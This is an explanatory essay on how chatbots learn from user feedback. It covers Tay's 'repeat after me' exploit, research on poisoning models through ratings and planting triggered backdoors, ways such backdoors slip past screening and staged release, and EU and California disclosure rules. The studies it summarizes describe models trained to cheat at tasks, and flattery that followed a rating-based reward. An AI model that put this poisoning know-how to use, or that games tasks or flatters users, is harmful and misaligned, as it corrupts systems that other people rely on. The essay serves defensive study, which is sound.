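Some users want a chatbot to get worse, either as a joke or for gain. Giving ratings to corrupt what the model learns is called feedback poisoning. An offensive answer doesn't prove that such an attack has worked, because users have easier ways to get one. Microsoft's Tay is the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but they mostly used one of those easier ways.

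### Tay and the repeat command

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated the style of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on March 23, 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the company said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler. According to The Washington Times (2016), when someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up". Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

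The evidence that Tay learned racism from its users is weak, although many reports concluded that it had. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced the attack on Tay through posts on 4chan, a message board where a thread about the bot began at 11 a.m. For almost six hours, people there tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, with little lasting effect. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

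The blogger first wrote that Tay had stored the dictated text and reused it in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. The blogger relied on public posts and had no access to Tay's code. If the corrected account is right, most of the worst tweets involved no learning, because Tay was posting words that users had supplied. In 2015, Gawker had used a similar method to get a Coca-Cola bot that retweeted fans' messages to post passages from *Mein Kampf*.

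The Verge's report, preserved in the AI Incident Database, attributes many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying but also describes one that nobody dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Microsoft's information page said the company had built Tay from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians, so the reply may have drawn on what Tay had learned before its release rather than on that day's users. None of these accounts gives a count of the repeated tweets, so their exact share is unknown.

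Microsoft's explanation left the question open. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologized, blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted a "critical oversight". As the blogger pointed out, it did not acknowledge the repeat command. A later history by IEEE Spectrum, also in the AI Incident Database, describes the command as a function built into Tay, while the blogger guessed that developers had left it in by mistake. Either way, Tay is poor evidence that users can corrupt a model's weights within a day.

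### BlenderBot 3 and the search for trolls

Meta expected abuse when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022. The bot's developers called their goal continual learning, but *BlenderBot 3* explains that they would train the model in successive large batches, not update it while people used it. That left time to look for bad data before each round.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers judged 31 percent of users' messages to be of poor quality. They considered 42 percent of those rude or inappropriate, which is about 13 percent of all messages.

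Ju and colleagues wanted to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls. They took 30,000 messages that paid workers had already labelled safe or unsafe, and divided samples of them among simulated users, about ten messages each. Simulated helpers always gave the right label, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong one 80 percent of the time. They then trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on a clean set, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

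To find suspicious labels, they trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and compared its predictions with the users' labels. One filter removed each label that differed from the prediction. Another removed everything from any user whose labels differed too often, and a third combined the two. The table gives the classifier's error rates in percent.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
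|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
| Remove both | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad data | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The combined filter did best against ordinary trolls because people who give one bad label tend to give others. A softer method uses the same idea to score each label:

trust = α × (probability the model gives this label) + (1 − α) × (average for the user's other labels)

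The number α sets how much the label itself counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.4. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the trust score is 0.65. If they average 0.2, the score is 0.3. With a cutoff of 0.5, the firm would keep the surprising label from the reliable user and drop the same label from the unreliable one.

Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter caught 83 percent of the bad examples, but 46 percent of the examples it removed were good. A firm that filtered real feedback this way could discard feedback from honest people with unusual views, making an already unrepresentative sample even less representative.

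The filters also failed against what Ju and colleagues called gaslight trolls, who send only messages that are subtly unsafe and label them all safe. Most of the filters were worse than using no filter against these trolls. The researchers suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so there was nothing to compare the trolls' labels with.

They also tried the approach on 527 real messages, judged by crowdworkers, from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Again, taking a user's other messages into account identified bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone. This experiment did not test whether removing the bad messages produced a better chatbot.

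Feedback from a website with many trolls can still be useful. Xu and colleagues trained a new version of BlenderBot 3 on data from the public site, and it did better than the original in human evaluations, although problems remained.

### What a single user's ratings could do

BlenderBot's trolls mostly misbehaved openly, but a more patient attacker could try to teach a model one falsehood while otherwise acting like everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who can write prompts and rate answers but can't write the answers or access the training data. This user prompts the model to give a chosen bad answer some of the time, then rates that answer up and the correct one down.

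The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback from a public dataset and used them to train open models with 7 billion weights. Their main training method, KTO, uses single likes and dislikes to adjust the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model.

In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a healthy answer and the attacker's answer. In the open-ended tests, it wrote its own answer, which another model judged.

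| What the attacker wanted | Training data | Multiple choice | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal | 200 bad examples in 2,000 | Rose from 5 percent to between 51 and 65 | Model kept to its original answer |
| Belief in false financial news | 100 bad examples and 10,000 clean ones | 73 percent, against 34 without bad examples | Model kept to its original answer in tests with up to 5,000 examples |
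| Insecure code | 200 bad examples in 2,000 | Rose to 53 percent | 60 percent |

The multiple-choice results show a real effect, since a few hundred ratings changed which claims the model favoured. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly moved, so a firm that looked only at such scores would have missed the change. But 51 percent on a two-option question is about what guessing would produce, so that model had gone from rejecting the invented animal to answering at about chance, which is still short of consistently accepting it.

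The attack mostly failed to plant false facts when the model was asked open questions, which is how people usually use chatbots. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40 percent of them bad, and the model still answered from its earlier knowledge. The exception was a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them bad, in which the false claims appeared in 16 percent of answers. A firm would probably notice if half of its training feedback were fake.

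This weakness seems to come from the attacker's limited access. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the model repeated them in 93 percent of open-ended answers. Training on ratings can therefore teach a model new facts, but a user who can only rate the model's own answers has much less control over what the model learns.

Insecure code was easier to teach. The attacker wanted the model to leave out a check that a program is talking to the right server, and the model left it out in 60 percent of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code with or without the check, so the ratings only had to make the insecure version more likely. If so, the more realistic danger is an attacker who makes a model's existing faults more frequent. A programmer might also overlook a missing security check more easily than a false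 claim about a strange animal.

The training method mattered too. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the researchers report 11 percent in multiple choice and 5 percent in open-ended answers. They call this comparable to the main results, but both figures are far below 51 and 65 percent.

It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to a commercial chatbot. Hillel and colleagues got GPT-5 to produce the chosen bad answer 43 percent of the time, so the attacker's first step works on a stronger model, but they had no way to retrain GPT-5 on the resulting ratings. A firm may filter those ratings, or use them to train a reward model, which is only one of several influences on the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge they couldn't evaluate such safeguards. None of the studies discussed here documents a confirmed case of someone corrupting a commercial chatbot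 through ratings.

### Why more honest data may not help

A firm with millions of ratings can expect a few hundred fake ones to have little effect on the average. If a firm has 10,000 honest ratings and 100 fake thumbs-ups, the fakes can raise the overall approval rate by at most 1 percentage point.

But a model learns to answer different questions differently, and an attacker can aim all 100 fake ratings at one question, such as the year the president took office. If only ten honest users rated answers to that question, 91 percent of the feedback on it is fake. Thousands of honest ratings of answers about recipes and spreadsheets don't contradict the fake ones. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, not their share.

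Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

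Souly and colleagues then looked at fine-tuning, which is closer to how firms use feedback. They trained Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests, but added examples of complying when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The attackers in these experiments could write the bad examples themselves, which someone rating answers can't do. The backdoors were also simple. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining a model on clean data alone, the backdoor gradually weakened, so clean data may help more when it comes after the bad data than when the two are mixed. They didn't test whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

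Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a small model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. Every request included the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72 percent of test questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

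Their explanation is that the bad examples are ambiguous by themselves, because the name and the number task always occur together and the model could link German to either one. Training tends to link it to the task, so the German doesn't appear in ordinary chat, where nobody asks for lists of numbers. The clean lists break that link because they have the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the likelier cause.

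Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for how much of the hidden behaviour a trigger brings out:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same kind of request). The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. For illustration, the researchers set a at 50 and c at 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 0.76, but adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

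The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a model on a more worrying behaviour, cheating at simple tasks. Each training example of cheating came with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When they tested the model with that instruction, 6.7 percent of its answers to general questions were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure rose to 15.7 percent when clean examples made up 80 percent of the training data. With a normal instruction, the rate stayed close to the original model's, so ordinary tests could easily miss the problem.

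These results are a reason to doubt that clean data will dilute poison, but not to expect honest ratings to generally make poisoning worse. Clarke and colleagues used two small open language models and an image classifier, and didn't test user ratings. The effect needs a trigger, clean examples of a similar kind and a minimum amount of poison, which was about 500 examples in one version of the German test. Unrelated clean data mostly weakened it.

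There is also some evidence that dilution works better when a firm trains on preferences. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rando and Tramèr in which an attack on RLHF failed to create a backdoor that worked on any request when less than about 5 percent of the preference data was bad. If success depends on that share, an attacker would need about 50,000 examples to corrupt a set as large as the one in Meta's love-reaction study, but a few hundred might be enough if it depends on the number of bad examples. The studies tested attacks on different behaviours with different methods, so they don't show which applies to a commercial chatbot.

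### How well defences might work

A firm can start by limiting how many ratings from one account enter a training set. With a limit of five, someone who wanted to supply 200 bad examples would need 40 accounts. This would stop the lone user Hillel and colleagues considered, but not a group or someone who can create accounts in bulk. The limit is easy to apply, and it matters most for a firm that deliberately selects rated answers, as Meta did in its love-reaction study, because selecting them makes both fake and honest ratings more common in the training set.

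Duplicate detection that compares exact wording catches an attacker who sends the same message repeatedly, but it can miss one who varies the prompts. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* worked at least as well when the researchers varied them. Meta's method for its character chatbots, which compares the meaning of conversations, should catch more of these variations. But similar questions alone aren't a sign of an attack, since thousands of honest people may also ask who the president is. A sudden rise in ratings that favour the same unusual answer, especially from new accounts, would be better evidence.

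Trusted annotators offer stronger protection, because the firm can use their judgments in place of users' ratings. When Meta's annotators compared answers to users' messages, a user's thumbs-up couldn't directly train the main reward model to favor a bad answer. But annotators cost money and may not recognize an obscure false claim or a subtle fault in code. Souly and colleagues also point out that an attacker could become one of the contractors who produce training data. A cheaper compromise is to have annotators check only the ratings that a filter flags as suspicious, plus a random sample of the rest to catch what the filter misses.

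Screening the content of the training data is less reliable. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The work of Clarke and colleagues suggests that a screen could fail because a batch looks harmless when a firm tests it alone and becomes harmful only when combined with other data.

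A separate test set helps if attackers can't influence it. The firm should write the questions itself or take them from trusted sources, and never use users' ratings to decide which answers are correct. But the set must also test the behaviour the attacker changed. General scores barely moved in *LLM Hypnosis*, and a test without the trigger would miss most backdoors. Since nobody can test every possible trigger phrase, the firm could concentrate on subjects where the new feedback is unusual. It could train one version with that feedback and another without it, then compare their answers on those subjects.

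Staged release, in which a new model first goes to a small share of users, works best for faults that many people will notice. It would probably have exposed something like Tay's repeat command before the whole public could use it. It is less likely to catch a narrow backdoor. If one message in a million contains the trigger, a trial with two million messages would include only about two. The people who sent them might not complain, and the attacker has good reason not to report the fault.

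Frequent updates cause a further problem, because an attacker can see how the model changed and adjust the next round of ratings. A product that retrains every few hours gives an attacker far more chances to do this than one that retrains every few months. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for calculating the most damage such an attacker could do. A firm could use that limit to decide how much accuracy to give up for safety. However, the paper works out the limit only for estimating an average and for simple classifiers that sort items into two groups, and firms still have no comparable guarantee for chatbots.

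After a successful attack, the firm can quickly return to an earlier model if it knows which version was still clean. But the fake ratings remain in its records and will corrupt the next model too unless the firm removes them. To do that, it needs to know which ratings came from the same accounts and which models it trained on them. Linking ratings to accounts can conflict with privacy. Anthropic, for example, separates feedback from the user's ID, which could make it harder to find everything a troll has rated. A firm could reduce the conflict by replacing each ID with a random code that links one user's ratings without naming the user, and deleting the codes once the risk of an attack has passed.

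## What the law makes firms disclose

Until recently, firms could largely choose what to tell the public about their training data. Since August 2025, the European Union has required firms to publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose AI models, and a California disclosure law took effect in January 2026. These documents can confirm that a firm trained a model on users' data, but they contain very little about how much of that data it used or how it affected the model.

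### The European form

The EU's AI Act requires firms to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used to train a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Firms must fill in the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The form has two yes-or-no questions about user data. The first is whether the firm trained the model on people's interactions with "the AI model", such as their prompts. The second is whether it used data from its other services or products, which might include email or social media. A firm that answers yes must describe those services in general terms and state whether the data was text, images, video or audio. The Commission calls this "minimal information".

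The form covers every stage of training, so a firm must include chats even if it used them only in post-training. It doesn't cover text that the model reads while answering, unless the model "actively learns" from it. Saved memories therefore count only if the firm trains on them. The form also excludes customer data that a firm uses to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

A firm that answers "no" about user data may still have trained on users' messages, because a dataset that fits several headings is reported only under the most relevant one, with an exception for synthetic data. Datasets labelled by paid workers belong under "other sources". When Meta trained its character chatbots, annotators compared alternative answers to real users' messages. A firm with a dataset like that could argue for listing it under either user data or "other sources".

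A firm must publish the summary for a new model by the day the model enters the EU market. For models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, firms have until August 2, 2027, so a missing summary for one of these models isn't a violation yet. A firm that trains a model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data significantly changes what the summary should say.

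The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models and restrict their access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3 percent of a firm's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a firm has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether the firm trained on specific content, so users can't find out this way what happened to a particular conversation.

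Most large firms waited until enforcement was close. In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before enforcement started. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by August 7, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December it had found 80 and listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but had none, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

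Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 firms had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, including some that hadn't published the form. The other requests concerned security and safety, so the reported priorities didn't include the use of people's chats. A firm that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

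### What five firms answered

OpenAI's answers are the easiest to misread. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answered "no" to the question about interactions with the model and "yes" to the one about its other products, which it listed as ChatGPT and Codex. A reader who stopped at the first answer would conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on chats, but the second answer indicates that it had.

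OpenAI probably answered "no" because it took "the AI model" to mean Astra itself. The summary is dated September 2, the day before Astra's release, so the public had not yet talked to it. Chats with older models in ChatGPT would then count as data from another product. But OpenAI applies the same document to all later releases of Astra. If it trains one of those on conversations with Astra, as Meta did with successive versions of its character model, it will need to change its answer.

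Anthropic answered yes to both questions in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated the day the model was released. One reason may be that Anthropic also lists data from employees' use of internal versions, which could include Opus 5 before its release. Of the five firms, only Anthropic mentions a feedback signal. It says it may train on chats and coding sessions if users submit feedback, for example with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allow it.

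Google is the most direct, writing in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) that "we use data collected from users", such as chats with Gemini Apps, to train AI models. But the document covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, from Gemini 3 Pro Image to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it doesn't show which models learned from chats. Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Google had answered only three of the form's six questions about sources.

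In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model, Meta answered yes twice and described the services only as "Data from 1st party services like Facebook and Instagram." The summary doesn't name the Meta AI assistant. Meta also answered "no" to the question about other sources, which covers datasets labelled by paid workers, although it writes elsewhere in the form that outside vendors had "curated and enriched" the data. Meta may have counted that work under another heading, but the summary doesn't make this clear.

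xAI now calls itself SpacexAI. Its summary helps with a question that press reports left open, which is whether Grok's training data included sessions from Cursor's customers. According to SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company updated for Grok 4.6, the extra training for the newer model used "anonymized Cursor workflow data". The word "anonymized" suggests records of real people at work, although the company doesn't define "workflow data" or state whose it was. SpacexAI also writes that the model is "continuously refined on new data" after June 2026. It gives no interval and doesn't specify that the new data comes from users, so this is weak evidence of continuous learning.

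Several of the descriptions use the word "may". OpenAI, for instance, writes that it "may use" interactions to train its models, including Astra, which leaves open whether it did. The yes-or-no answers are more useful here because in them the firm says whether it used such data for the model.

The last column below gives two grades from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the first for transparency and the second for usefulness. Both are on a scale from A+ to F.

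| Firm and model | Date (2026) | Chats with this model | Other products | Source described | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | No | Yes | ChatGPT, Codex | C+, D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | July 23 | Yes | Yes | Chats, coding sessions, feedback, employees' use | C, D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | July 2 | Use of chats confirmed in the description | Use of product data confirmed in the description | Gemini Apps | C+, C |
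| Meta, Muse Spark | July | Yes | Yes | Facebook, Instagram | C, D+ |
| SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | August 12 | Yes | Yes | Grok; Cursor data mentioned elsewhere in the form | C, C |

The grades cover the whole form, not only user data. The lab's complaints include vague wording, missing details and documents that are hard to find. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Some of these developers have a simpler task. The Swiss group's Apertus model, for example, uses only public datasets. A good grade doesn't mean the information is true, because, as Maynard points out, firms report every figure themselves and nobody audits it.

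### California's AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post high-level summaries of their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law lists 12 topics for these summaries, including where the datasets came from, roughly how many data points they contain, whether they include personal information, and when the developer collected and first used them. Unlike the EU form, the list has no separate item about chats.

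OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the sources of training data. This confirms that some data comes from users, but doesn't separate it from data that comes from paid trainers. The only quantity given is "trillions of tokens" for all the data combined. The EU summary is more informative, since it at least covers a particular model.

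Meta has a page of questions and answers on topics that match the law's list. Meta writes there that its datasets include "user-generated data" and that labels on the data might show "human ratings". Those ratings could come from users or paid annotators. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* similarly lists data from users of Google's products, and their interactions with the model, among the training data.

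Anthropic also posted a document. Model Republic's commentary *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* reports that a program for detecting AI-written text classified all of it as AI-generated, and that the file's title still contained the word "DRAFT". Such detectors can be wrong, and a document drafted by AI may still be accurate. The word "DRAFT" is a better reason for anyone checking the document to compare it with Anthropic's other disclosures.

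xAI challenged the law in federal court before it took effect. The company argued that forced disclosure would take its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and that the law compels speech in violation of the First. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Sokhansanj describes AB 2013 as modest on its face, and xAI has since published an EU summary on many of the same topics. That makes it harder to argue that any high-level summary would give away its secrets, although the EU form leaves out some details that California's law covers.

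### Cases against firms

Both kinds of disclosure rely on firms to describe their own practices truthfully. Regulators can demand internal records, and some have penalized firms for how they used people's messages or recordings.

The clearest chatbot case comes from South Korea, where Scatter Lab ran apps, including Science of Love, that analyzed private KakaoTalk messages people uploaded. The apps' terms mentioned using data to develop new services. The company used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab hadn't removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training. It also decided that a general mention of new services was not valid consent to build a chatbot, and fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

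Besides training Luda, Scatter Lab stored about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, and Luda chose its replies from them. A user could therefore receive a sentence that a real person had sent to a friend. Copying sentences from a database exposes people more directly than training a model's weights on them.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its 2023 case over the voice assistant Alexa, Amazon had assured users that they could delete their voice recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon kept some transcripts after parents had asked for deletion, held children's recordings indefinitely by default, and used such data to improve its algorithms. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving products with data that people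 had asked it to delete.

In February 2024, the FTC extended this point to policy changes, warning AI companies that a firm may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. The FTC did not accuse any firm or impose a penalty in the post. By its standard, a quiet edit that covers old chats is much riskier than the change Anthropic openly announced in 2025, although the design of Anthropic's pop-up could still raise a separate question about whether users understood what they were accepting.

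The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both firms, CBS News reported. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC has not announced any finding that either firm misused conversations.

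In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis and had not told people enough about it. The authority also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, so the fine can't serve as proof that the training was unlawful.

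Regulators have sometimes changed a firm's practice without a fine. In 2024, the social network X began training Grok on people's public posts and offered an opt-out. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court, and X agreed to permanently stop using the public posts of users in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, according to Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts*. Law Society of Ireland's *AI training comes under DPC scrutiny* (2025) reports that the commission opened another inquiry in April 2025, partly into whether X had properly informed users. The Swiss regulator, by contrast, closed its inquiry after noting that users could object to the use of their public posts, according to FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). X's rules therefore differed between neighbouring countries, and none of these outcomes directly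 concerned private chats with Grok.

### What firms can still keep to themselves

The EU form requires firms to give only a broad range for the total amount of text, and the highest range starts at 10 trillion tokens. A million chats of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or 0.01 percent of 10 trillion. A firm that trained on that many chats could give the same answers on the form if it had used a thousand times as many, or only one.

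The amount of data would be an imperfect guide anyway, because a small dataset can have a large effect in post-training, as it did in Meta's love-reaction study. To judge that effect, an outsider would need to know which signals the firm used and how much weight it gave them. Neither the EU form nor AB 2013 requires firms to disclose this.

If the EU rules had applied to OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, the company could have given the same answers about user data before and after it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it was already training on people's preferences. The form has no place to report the new reward or the flattery that followed. The rules also don't require firms to train a comparison model without user data.

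Some researchers have asked firms to disclose more. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, includes a question about the five largest sources of usage data by volume. xAI scored zero on that question. A full answer would give a better idea of the amounts involved but wouldn't reveal how the firm turned conversations into rewards.

Firms defend this secrecy mainly on commercial grounds, and the law partly allows it on those grounds. The Commission designed its form to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The concern is reasonable, because a rival that knew what Meta had learned about thumbs-ups, for example, could skip the experiments. Exact weights and filter settings could also help someone corrupt a model with fake ratings.

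Trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding everything. Open Future (2024) argued that it should not be a "blanket justification" when the public has legitimate reasons to know what went into a model. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have all described signals they trained on and failures that followed, which suggests that a firm could name its main signals without ruining its business. This doesn't prove that full disclosure would be harmless, because the firms chose what to reveal and when.

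The European Commission doesn't require any personal information in the summaries. The privacy argument is strongest against publishing the conversations themselves and much weaker against publishing totals. A firm could report that it trained on 40 million conversations, and that 2 percent of them had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, without exposing the people who wrote them.

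## Testing a firm's statement about learning from users

Because the legal forms leave so much out, most people will judge a firm by its help pages, announcements and executives' posts. A single sentence in these can combine a fact, a hope and a promise. Readers without technical training can separate the three by asking the same six questions of each statement.

### Six questions and five grades

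1. What changes? The firm should name the component: the weights, a memory, the instructions, or something else such as a filter or router.
2. Whose data does the firm use? "Users" can mean everyone, people with personal accounts, or the few who press a rating button.
3. When? The firm should give the period the data comes from and the date or interval of the change.
4. For whose benefit? A change can help the person who supplied the data, all users, business customers, advertisers or the firm itself.
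5. Shown by what measurement? The best evidence compares two versions that differ only in whether the firm trained them on user data.
6. With which exceptions? These include data the firm never uses and data it still uses after an opt-out.

A firm may be using feedback only to refine instructions, pick a more suitable model or improve how the product looks things up, although S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) describes a common belief that AI applications learn on the job.

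The same digest covers TTT-E2E, a research method from the chipmaker Nvidia in which a model does adjust its weights as it reads a text. If a firm used such a method in a product, users would need to know whether the firm keeps the adjusted weights after the conversation and whether it uses them for other users.

The answers lead to one of five grades. The examples are invented.

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
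|---|---|---|
| Supported | Published evidence fits the claim as an ordinary reader would understand it | "We retrain the model monthly", with dated versions and a description of the method |
| Unsupported | The claim is specific enough to test, but nobody has published the evidence | "Your chats cut errors by a tenth", with no data |
| Too vague to test | No result could count against the claim | "Your feedback makes us better" |
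| Misleading by omission | The words are accurate, but the firm leaves out something that would change what a reader believes or does | "Opt out and we won't train on your chats", when the firm still trains on rated ones |
| False | Published evidence contradicts the claim | "The model learns as you type", when its weights change only at each release |

A sentence that makes several claims needs a separate grade for each. A claim graded "unsupported" may still be true, because the firm may have good evidence that it hasn't published. A firm's own figures can support a claim if the firm explains how it got them, though an outside test would be stronger evidence.

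### Claims about who benefits

On its main website, OpenAI tells users that sharing their content helps its models become "more accurate and better at solving your specific problems". It adds that sharing "also" improves the models' general capabilities and safety, so readers will naturally assume the first benefit is personal.

| Question | OpenAI's answer on that page, dated March 13, 2026 |
|---|---|
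| What changes? | "Our models", through further training, which means the weights |
| Whose data? | People who use its services for individuals |
| When? | "Over time" |
| For whose benefit? | The user's "specific problems", and the models in general |
| Shown by what measurement? | None given |
| With which exceptions? | Opting out, temporary chats and business products, but not the exception for rated answers |

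The claim that OpenAI trains on users' conversations is supported, since the company also named ChatGPT as a source of training data in its EU summaries. The claim about "your specific problems" is unsupported, because everyone who uses the new model gets the same weights, including people who opted out. OpenAI's name for the setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is more accurate. Brigham Young University's *ChatGPT privacy model training and more* says that turning training off won't change users' experience of ChatGPT.

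A more generous reading is that "your" means "people like you". If thousands of accountants let OpenAI train on chats about tax forms, the next model may handle tax forms better, which would benefit each of them. OpenAI could test this by training one version with these chats and one without, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

OpenAI writes "When you allow your content to be used" in the help-center version of the page and "When you share your content" on its main website. The copies show two pages with different wording rather than a change to one page. The main website's page dates from March 2026 and this help-center copy from August, but OpenAI was already using "allow" in the help center in June.

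"Allow" is more accurate than "share", because anyone who types a message shares it with OpenAI in the ordinary sense, including people who have opted out of training. But "allow" still suggests a decision that many users never made. OpenAI explains in *What if I want to keep my history on* that data sharing is "enabled for you by default" on personal plans, so someone who has never opened the settings counts as allowing it.

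Between the June and August copies, OpenAI added that it may use support conversations to improve its services, including its models, if the user has training turned on. A customer who writes to OpenAI about a billing problem may therefore be supplying training data. Both copies are dated "3 days ago", which doesn't tell someone reading a saved copy later what the actual date was.

Anthropic made a broader promise when it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. It told users that their data would improve its models' skills, such as coding, "ultimately leading to better models for all users". Anthropic was clear about whose data it meant, but "all users" includes business customers, who share in any improvement even though Anthropic excludes their own chats from that data.

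The promise of better models is too vague to test, because "ultimately" sets no deadline and "better" isn't defined. Even a disappointing model next year wouldn't contradict it. The claim about coding is specific enough to test, but it is unsupported. Anthropic has confirmed that it trained Claude Opus 5 on chats, but a higher coding score than an older model's could still come from better methods, more computing power or other data.

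Meta uses the word "improve" for several different things, and none of the following statements is specific enough to test. On its page about training data, Meta writes that people's interactions allow "continuous improvement of AI features". Meta says in *Privacy Matters* (2023) that it uses what people share with its AI features "to improve our products and for other purposes". In a notice for people who chat with businesses through its AI, Meta says that their messages "may be used to improve AI at Meta".

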